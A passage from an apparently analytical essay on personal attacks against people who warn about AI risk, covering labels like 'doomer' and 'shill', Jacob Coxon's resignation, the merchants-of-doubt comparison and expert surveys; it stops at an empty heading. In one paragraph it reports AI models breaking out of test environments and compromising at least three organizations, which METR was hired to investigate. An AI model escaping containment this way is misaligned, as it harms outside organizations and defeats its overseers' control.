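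Unlike most accusations, the training gave students a way to distinguish good sources from bad ones, which is why real experts gained from it. Saying that a researcher has donors doesn't help listeners do this, because almost every research organization is funded by someone.

### Trust, belief and support for a policy

An attack that damages a scientist's reputation may do little to reduce support for the policy she recommends. Gierth and Bromme's comments about motives reduced trust in the source but had no detectable extra effect on belief, and the same was true of the pushy messages in M. J. Smith's 1977 experiment. Barnes and colleagues found a large effect on belief but didn't measure trust, so we can't tell how far trust had to fall to produce it.

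Funding disclosures may affect what people do less than what they believe. The American physicians said they would be less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial, but the survey asked about hypothetical drugs. Besley and colleagues cite a review of research on financial ties in medicine, which found that disclosing these ties tends to lower trust in researchers and the perceived quality of their work. Even so, patients do not seem to become much less willing to take part in clinical trials.

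None of these experiments measured support for a policy separately. The closest measure is the question about whether the government should pay attention to a partnership's results, but Besley and colleagues combined it with questions about diet and sharing. The effect on policy support could well be smaller than the effect on trust or belief, because people have other reasons for their political views. A listener who stops believing the radio scientist might still want limits on AI companies because he is worried about his job, while another who believes every word might oppose limits because he thinks other countries would ignore them.

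### AI researchers and their funders

No published experiment seems to give people the same warning about AI and vary only whether the scientist works for a company, a university or an institute funded by philanthropists. Existing surveys are broader. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, reports that a panel of American adults surveyed from 2023 to 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The measures included credibility, caution and freedom from bias. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* attributes the difference mainly to worry that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which took part in the research, reports that opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025 and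 were less divided by party than opinions of climate science.

Walter and colleagues compared fields, so their results don't show whether people distinguish between scientists who build AI systems and those who warn about them. The field's poor reputation might lead people to distrust a scientist who warns about AI, even though she shares their worry.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 52.1% supported industry funding of AI research, compared with 46.5% for federal funding. This doesn't show that people trust company research more, because someone could want companies to pay so that taxpayers don't have to, and still disbelieve what the companies report. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies, but it averages a question about whether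 they put safety before profit with one about whether they can control the systems they create. A low score could therefore reflect doubts about their motives or their ability.

Specialists do care where research comes from. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts in AI safety and ethics questioned the rigor and neutrality of industry research. One suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against work from traditional universities. These are the opinions of a small group of insiders, and the public may react differently.

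Results from other fields suggest different predictions for each kind of employer. Purdue's presence did little to help a partnership, so a university position may not help an AI scientist as much as she hopes. The Union of Concerned Scientists did help, which is encouraging for nonprofits that warn about AI, but participants weren't told who funded it. AI institutes often can't expect their funding to go unmentioned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that the advocacy group ControlAI had sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views. Researchers could show participants such a video with and without a prominent notice of the sponsor, then ask separately about the presenter's honesty, the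 size of the risk and support for regulation.

Employees who warn about their own company speak against their own interests, which should make them especially convincing, but the only comparable evidence here shows no such effect. Half of the Dutch psychiatrists in the study by Tijdink and colleagues read a version in which the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects. Readers found this bad news more credible than good news, but Tijdink and colleagues detected no additional credibility when the drug's maker had funded the trial and the result therefore went against its interest. The public may respond differently to an employee who resigns in protest, because a resignation is much harder to overlook than a line about funding.

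*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that a prominent policy article had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, and that policymakers might read the article very differently if they knew. The studies of doctors suggest that disclosure would have a small effect unless somebody drew attention to the ties.

Informal tests of messengers are hard to interpret because changing the messenger can also change the message. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, ran focus groups on warnings about AI. Its first script referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and some participants dismissed its account of future problems as fearmongering. The second script replaced those references with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was considerably more persuasive. Distrust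 of the executives may explain the difference, but so may the incident itself, which was real and new to most participants.

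## The labels put on those who warn

In the public dispute over AI, critics often make their accusations in one word, such as "doomer", "cultist", "grifter" or "shill", whereas each charge against a scientist in the experiments on accusations took at least a sentence. These words are different accusations, and some of them contradict each other, though many people use them interchangeably.

### What each label alleges

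People who call someone a doomer suggest that he expects disaster because he is gloomy or has poor judgment, but they don't question his sincerity. The word covers a wide range of opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Newton reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. Someone who agreed with Hubinger could still think humanity will probably survive, which is hard to guess from the word "doomer".

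Calling someone a "cultist" implies that he is sincere but believes out of loyalty to a group, and would go on believing whatever the evidence. Critics are usually referring to effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use data and reason to do as much good as they can. Some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and rogue AI.

A grifter does not believe the warning, or does not care whether it is true, and frightens people for money or attention. A shill says what someone is secretly paying them to say, and may or may not believe it.

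| Label | Does the person believe the warning? | What would support the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Yes | A record of predicting disasters that didn't happen |
| Cultist | Yes, regardless of evidence | Signs that the group punishes members who change their minds |
| Grifter | No | Private statements that contradict the public ones |
| Shill | Perhaps | Undisclosed payments or instructions |

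Nobody can be both a cultist and a grifter about the same warning, because a cultist believes it too strongly and a grifter doesn't believe it. A critic who applies every label to one speaker hasn't worked out what is wrong with her. A movement can include fanatics, frauds and paid spokespeople, but a critic who wants to dismiss a particular member still has to show which of these she is.

A critic who is willing to switch labels can hold almost anything a warner does against him, because evidence against one label can also look like evidence for another. A warner who gives up a fortune to speak is probably not a grifter, but the critic can treat the sacrifice as a sign of fanaticism. If the warner keeps the fortune, the critic can call him a grifter.

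### Defensive stereotyping

Research by Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda suggests one reason a ready-made label might appeal to people who dislike a warning. They found that when someone fits several stereotypes, as most people do, an audience's feelings affect which one comes to mind. In experiments published in 1999, a Black doctor praised or criticized participants, who then did word tasks that showed which stereotypes they were thinking of. Criticism brought the stereotype of Black people to mind and suppressed the stereotype of doctors. Praise had the opposite effect.

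Defensive stereotyping means activating a negative stereotype of someone who has said something unwelcome. Geoffrey Hinton could remind listeners of Nobel laureates or of doomers. They have a reason to think of him as a doomer if they want to reject his warning, and as a laureate if they welcome it. But they can think of him as a doomer only if they already have a stereotype of doomers, which is one thing that columnists and politicians provide when they popularize the word.

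No experiment seems to have tested this with AI warnings, and the idea is hard to apply to them. The doctor was Black before he criticized anyone, but a doomer is by definition someone who warns of doom. A listener could therefore think of the word on hearing such a warning, without wanting to reject the warning. The label also makes it easy to argue in a circle by calling Hinton a doomer because he warns of catastrophe and then disbelieving his warning because he is a doomer.

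Researchers could avoid this difficulty by measuring thoughts about traits that do not follow from the warning, such as fanaticism or greed. They could have the same scientist tell some engineers that their own work endangers the public, and tell others that the company's managers are endangering it. If the accused engineers were quicker than the others to think of fanatics, that would be evidence of defensive stereotyping.

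### From bootleggers to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, set out an influential version of these accusations in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who would benefit from rules that keep out smaller rivals. He also suggested that people whose salaries or grants depended on alarm about AI were probably bootleggers, and he compared part of the movement to a cult.

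The scheme avoids the contradiction between the labels by giving them to different people. It is also a reasonable account of how a law can attract an odd coalition. But it doesn't show whether the law is good, since Baptists could have been right about the harm from drinking even though gangsters supported the same law for other reasons.

Andreessen acknowledged that questioning people's motives was not enough, and he went on to answer their arguments. He wrote that a machine has no desires of its own, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a category error. People who warn about AI risk usually reply that a system could do great damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it, without wanting anything in the human sense, and neither argument depends on who funds the people making it.

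Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that in October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks expanded the charge in November, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of organizations that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,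 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. She estimates that together they have spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI.

Sacks argued that this money had changed public opinion, citing polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about what the billionaires discuss. If he is right, a campaign about extinction probably did not cause most of the distrust.

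### The charge that extinction talk is industry hype

Critics on the left have long made a different accusation, that talk of extinction serves the AI companies. In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, published a version of this argument titled *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril writes that the heads of American tobacco companies agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened.

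In Kayser-Bril's account, politicians in early 2023 were concerned with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That March, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned all this in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story was useful and kept telling it.

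The sequence is suggestive, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as fear that European companies would fall behind. Criticism of Musk is fair, since he signed the letter and started an AI company the same year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, so they broke no promise by not pausing. The companies' use of the warning also doesn't explain why people outside them give it. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risk.

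This charge also fits badly with Sacks's. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction protects companies from regulation, while Sacks thinks it is meant to bring regulation about. A company might want both, if it hoped to avoid rules on discrimination and to have expensive safety rules imposed on its smaller rivals. But Kayser-Bril and Sacks allege different plots, so neither accusation supports the other, even for a reader who finds both partly convincing.

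### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that improves itself.

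Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but far fewer people noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million. Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he thought the company was trying its best.

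The attacks on Coxon's motives began within days. Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Fox that the resignation was "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to frighten the public into accepting a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. The word "orchestrated" appeared again a week later in Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Sacks and his co-hosts on the technology podcast *All-In* also suggested the alarm was a "psyop" tied to election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

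On September 14, Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and his legacy. Speaking by phone to a conference in Los Angeles, he dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and promised that "the robots will not be taking over". He also asked why the heads of AI companies would want rules that could cripple their own businesses.

"Orchestrated" could mean that somebody directed Coxon to resign, which would be a serious accusation. It could also mean that sympathetic people helped him get attention, as publicists do for most authors. In the remarks that Talking Points Memo quotes, Sacks didn't name an organizer. The post's reach is weak evidence of one, because there are simpler explanations for it. Lichtenberg points out that by September most Americans opposed data centers in their area and many blamed them for rising electricity bills, so a warning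 about AI reached people who already disliked the industry. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that recent incidents and technical breakthroughs had raised the stakes, that fear attracts attention, and that Coxon set off a reaction he had not foreseen.

Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So we can't tell from the number of views whether Coxon was right or whether somebody arranged them.

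Coxon was accused of promoting Anthropic for profit. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is strong evidence against one version of the grifter charge, since a young researcher who only wanted money would probably have waited. He may have other interests, such as attention or a career as a critic, and leaving early doesn't answer the charge of fanaticism. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* has a mocking headline, but its opening paragraph reports that he didn't stand to profit.

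### Who posted the attacks

Tyler Johnston investigated where the criticism came from. In Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, he describes using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading attacks on people who warn about AI. He then sorted their posts into nine "lines of attack". Among them were:

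- that effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- that AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
- criticism of METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities
- that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary

The attacks predated Coxon's resignation, but each became much more frequent right after it. Johnston also connects the increase to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development.

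He concludes that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political allies wrote or amplified much of this material. The group included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, Andreessen's firm, and *All-In*. Other frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing commentators who regard safety fears as hype.

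The method can show that these accounts were active and posted at the same time, but not what share of all criticism they produced, because Johnston looked for accounts that were already spreading the attacks. An ordinary user who called Coxon a crank once, in words that didn't match a search term, would not appear. A burst of posts after a famous resignation isn't a sign of coordination either, since people who had never met would also have reacted that week. It would help to compare these accounts with those that praised Coxon. If the praise was just as concentrated in time and came just as often from organizations with a stake in the outcome, the pattern would be normal for a political fight. Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be better evidence of a campaign.

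Johnston also decided what counted as an attack, and included the claim about liability law. That claim is an argument against regulation, and someone could make it while thinking highly of Coxon. Including it makes the nine categories a poor measure of source derogation, though they may be a fair measure of opposition to the safety movement.

Johnston has a side in the dispute. The newsletter Obsolete describes him as a member of the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, and reports that he had earlier caught a group linked to Leading the Future paying a contractor that used fake AI "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about this and had dropped the vendor. Johnston's record suggests that he knows where to look, but also that he expected to find an industry campaign. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize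 AI risk and that they too deserve skepticism, so the critics' accusation applies to both sides.

### The critics' strongest case

The critics have a better case than Sacks's remark about an "op" suggests, and much of it rests on facts that warners don't dispute.

The best evidence for these labels concerns money. A few donors support many of the organizations that warn about AI, so those organizations can't be counted as fully independent voices. The donors have paid for a lot of advocacy and are no longer political underdogs. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported shortly before the November elections that political action committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, and that their best-known opponent, which had started with more than $100 million, had raised nothing in the latest quarter.

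Warners reply that the billion dollars was not all spent on publicity. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying the risk, and Open Philanthropy, which she identifies as by far the largest funder, has paid for technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supports nonpartisan work and regards AI as enormously promising as well as risky. Adelstein added that the agreement of some wealthy people is no argument against a risk. He is right, and his point answers people who treat the donations as proof that the risk is imaginary, but it does not address the more modest criticism that the donors have made concern look more widespread than it is.

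The donations also can't explain every warning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Their salaries come from the companies that a slowdown would restrict. They may have other reasons to exaggerate, but philanthropic funding isn't an obvious one.

Paid work with online creators is harder to defend. A viewer who likes a science presenter may assume that the presenter came to the subject of a sponsored video about extinction independently, and ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow reached a very large audience. Defenders can say that charities pay to publicize many causes, including vaccination, and that sponsorship doesn't make an accurate video inaccurate. That is a good defense if viewers can easily see who paid. If they can't, the sponsor is benefiting from the presenter's reputation for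 independence, and a critic who points this out is giving viewers information they need, though the critic must still find an error in the video to show that it is wrong.

Some of the people who warn about AI risk also have social ties to one another and to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a gathering at a Bay Area venue popular with people worried about extinction, where a panel discussed how to talk to the public about AI catastrophe. One panelist was Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI systems can evade human control. Newton, whose column took Coxon's side on the risk, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. People who share friends, employers and parties may find it hard to disagree with one another.

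Adelstein answers that the movement is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose, and mocks the idea of a cult devoted to "saving 50,000 lives a year". The mockery doesn't settle much, because a group can do admirable work and still discourage dissent. His point about fragmentation is stronger, because Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, blogs and nonprofits that use similar language but may not coordinate, and specialists in most small fields know each other. Even so, the public support that Coxon received from Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers should count for less than the same support from strangers at different companies. It is stronger evidence about Anthropic, where they work, than evidence that AI will cause extinction.

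Finally, some companies could gain from regulation. A company with billions of dollars can afford safety tests and lawyers that a start-up can't, and developers of free, open-source models might be unable to comply at all. Warnings can also work as advertising, because saying that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is impressive. Newton concedes that such reasons make AI companies flawed messengers. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

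How convincing this is depends on the rule. Large companies could well profit from an expensive license, but probably not from the bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development. Trump asked why executives would request rules that hurt them. He meant to cast doubt on the executives, but his question is a fair objection to the theory that they are acting out of greed. The timing of some warnings also fits the theory poorly. In a 2022 talk, before Claude existed, Hubinger predicted that an AI that thought it could kill us might do so.

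Some leaders of AI companies also spend money and effort fighting the people who warn about AI risk. OpenAI's chief strategy officer attacked safety advocates in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes regulation. Anyone who claims that all those who warn are working for the AI companies has to explain this opposition.

### Attacks with arguments and attacks instead of them

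One way to separate attacks on the people who warn from arguments about AI is to delete everything a critic says about people and see what is left. In Andreessen's essay, this removes the charge that some of them are "bootleggers" who stand to profit from regulation. His argument that machines have no desires remains, and it deserves an answer because it is about AI.

The argument about China also survives. Trump says the United States leads the world in AI and that slowing down would waste the lead. This could be a strong objection to a pause, but not to the warning. A person could believe that AI might escape human control and also that an American pause would only let a Chinese company lose control of it first. The liability argument has the same limit, because both arguments are about what to do. People who use them alongside "hoax" or "psyop" may lead listeners to think they have also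 refuted the risk.

Sacks's remarks about Coxon are almost entirely about motives. So is the statement from a Pentagon account, which the White House shared, that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Neither mentions anything Coxon said about AI. Trump's promise about the robots does concern AI, but it is a denial without supporting reasons.

Kayser-Bril's article is a mixed case. His account of how politicians' attention shifted from present harms to future ones is an argument about policy that people can check against the record. But he says little about whether AI could cause extinction, beyond remarking that executives rely more on popular images from *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. He may be right about some executives, but the remark doesn't address researchers' technical arguments.

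Several attacks contain detailed facts that don't bear on the claim they are meant to discredit. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that effective altruists secretly created Humans First, a campaign that presents itself as a bipartisan movement and recruited prominent conservatives. If so, people who thought the movement was spontaneous should revise their estimate of how many conservatives are worried. The article also calls the group a "censorship vehicle", which its founders' affiliations could not prove.

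*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. It also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets over half its money from the federal government, and that Anthropic favors METR as an outside evaluator. The chief executive's opinion about borders has no clear connection to the accuracy of METR's tests, and RAND's government funding is no reason to expect METR to err in a particular direction.

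METR's relationship with Anthropic is more relevant. Anthropic had just hired it to investigate incidents in which the company's models broke out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. An investigator who wants more work from a client has a reason to go easy on it, which would lead METR to understate the danger. But some of the rules under discussion would require AI companies to admit outside evaluators, so METR might also benefit from alarm about AI. A critic would need to examine the investigation itself, including what the models did and how METR knows, to find out whether either interest has affected its work.

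## Calling skeptics merchants of doubt

People who warn about AI, in turn, compare skeptics to the scientists who helped cigarette makers deny that smoking causes cancer. This merchants-of-doubt frame is the claim that skeptics of a risk manufacture uncertainty on behalf of an industry. It is named after *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. An early example is Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*, from May 2023, which concludes that technology companies are imitating the tobacco industry. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent voice warning about AI, had sent its author a study of how these companies influence the academics who study AI.

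Calling skeptics "merchants of doubt" attacks their motives, as "shill" does, but the accusation is more specific. Historians have documented in detail what the tobacco companies did, so anyone can check how closely the dispute over AI resembles that case.

### What the tobacco companies did

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at a hotel in New York. Researchers had produced tumors in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, and newspapers had reported the results. The executives hired a public relations firm, published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to investigate, and set up a committee to fund research. Much of the research the industry funded over the following decades was good. One recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease. But the companies preferred studies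 of other causes of illness, which let them keep saying that scientists had not settled whether smoking was harmful.

Scientists had largely agreed that smoking causes lung cancer by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reviewed some 7,000 papers and concluded the same. The tobacco companies' own researchers had privately reached that conclusion too. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product". Outsiders read most of the companies' internal documents only decades later, after people sued.

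Oreskes and Conway also found the same few scientists in one dispute after another. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he helped found an institute that defended President Reagan's missile defense plan and later disputed global warming. Fred Singer, another physicist, questioned the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, secondhand smoke and climate change. Oreskes and Conway think anti-communism motivated these men more than money did, because the men saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism.

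Someone who compares AI skeptics to these people should be able to point to four things:

1. Experts broadly agree that the danger is real.
2. The industry knows this and denies it in public.
3. The industry pays people or organizations to spread doubt.
4. The same few experts have defended several unrelated products.

Whether the label fits depends mostly on whether experts agree and whether the industry knows they do. If experts are still divided, a company that funds doubters is supporting one side of a real dispute. If its managers think their product is safe, they may be biased or wrong, but they aren't lying. A history like Singer's is a good clue, because someone who finds the evidence inconclusive on cigarettes, acid rain and the climate probably isn't judging each on its merits. But it is only a clue, since an expert can mislead the public about one product without having defended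 others.

### Baum's forecast

*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, from a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarizes a 2018 paper by the institute's director, Seth Baum. Baum considered whether people might use doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He distinguished "intellectual" skepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of the question, from "politicized" skepticism, which is meant to do something else, such as prevent regulation. He acknowledged that one statement can serve both purposes, and he took no position on whether the skeptics were right.

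In 2018 he had only suggestive evidence. He found no advertising campaigns and few attacks on people who worried about superintelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had quoted someone comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologized. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in earlier decades after failing to keep grand promises. A few technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, were publicly skeptical. But a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build general AI had found only two that dismissed the danger.

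Baum nonetheless thought that a campaign of doubt could work even better for superintelligence than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best are also the ones building it, whereas the experts on lung cancer weren't tobacco growers. Many researchers without company ties were already skeptical, so a company could quote them without paying them. Nobody can run safety trials on superintelligence before it exists, and one failed trial might be a catastrophe, so the uncertainty could last a long time.

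Baum's remedies were mostly preventive. Honest skeptics could turn down speaking invitations from people who wanted to use their remarks politically. Researchers could work toward a consensus and publicize it, and could talk to AI companies before denial became company policy. If a campaign started anyway, people debunking it should lead with the correct information to avoid making the false claim more familiar. He also wanted the AI community to reject demands for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, since the proof might arrive too late.

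Baum's forecast has turned out about half right. Political money has arrived in large amounts, and critics no longer apologize for personal attacks. But the plainest denial has come from a politician, Trump, who called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Several of the largest developers have instead expressed concern about superintelligence, which Baum had mentioned as an alternative. He thought companies might do this to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as Kayser-Bril now alleges. As for the remedies, researchers have produced many surveys since 2018 but not the consensus he hoped for.

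### Do experts agree?

Oreskes had found strong agreement about climate change in 2004. None of the 928 abstracts of scientific papers she examined disputed human-caused warming. People who write about AI don't agree on whether there is a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, and cites a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) as evidence. The survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mentions a "lack of apparent consensus" among experts on the future of AI.

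That survey, from October 2023, is the largest of its kind. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares give the results for one question, on the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

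The gap between those two figures shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5% or less, though few ruled catastrophe out. Their answers can have added at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

Few respondents were confident either way. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The question of pace is much closer to what politicians and lobbyists are arguing about.

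Skeptics object to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organizers invited about 20,000 researchers, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the results exaggerate the field's concern. At the extreme, if nobody who didn't take part would have given extinction a 10% chance, only 5 to 7% of all invited researchers would have.

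The truth is probably much closer to the published figures. The journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, adds in an *FAQ* defending its method that it asked four differently worded questions about extinction or something similar. Three produced a median of 5% and one a median of 10%. This answers the worry that a single loaded question produced the result, but not Dietterich's objection to the survey's general outlook or the absence of his own estimate.

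Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning about the reasons for their views. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A label like "skeptic" tends to hide that a person can think a danger deserves attention and also think that other people exaggerate it.

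Field's results also help in judging the charge that money explains skepticism. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
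| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If company salaries were the main cause of doubt, industry staff should be far more skeptical than academics. In Field's survey, they were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but with fewer than twenty industry staff in the sample, a difference that size could be chance. They were slightly less skeptical on the other statements. The large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else. The comparison is limited because some academics receive company grants, the sample was small, and the response rate was only 10%.

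Field suggests instead that many experts are skeptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned people knew the least about such concepts. Ignorance could produce skepticism, or people who find the subject silly might not read about it, and neither explanation involves anyone paying for doubt.

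AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so newer estimates matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions that a panel of experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A skeptic who doubts that AI will advance so quickly can therefore have a low estimate of the risk without disagreeing with the panel about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

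The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. In a separate study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that they counted AI's dangerous capabilities among the likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years.

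Experts largely agree that AI could do serious damage and that researchers should work to prevent it. A lobbyist who told Congress that no serious scientist worries about catastrophe would be misrepresenting the field. But experts don't agree that AI will probably cause extinction, or on whether the chance is nearer to 1% or 30%. Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero puts him in a minority, but it doesn't contradict a finding the way denying the link between smoking and cancer would have in 1970.

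### Who pays, and for what

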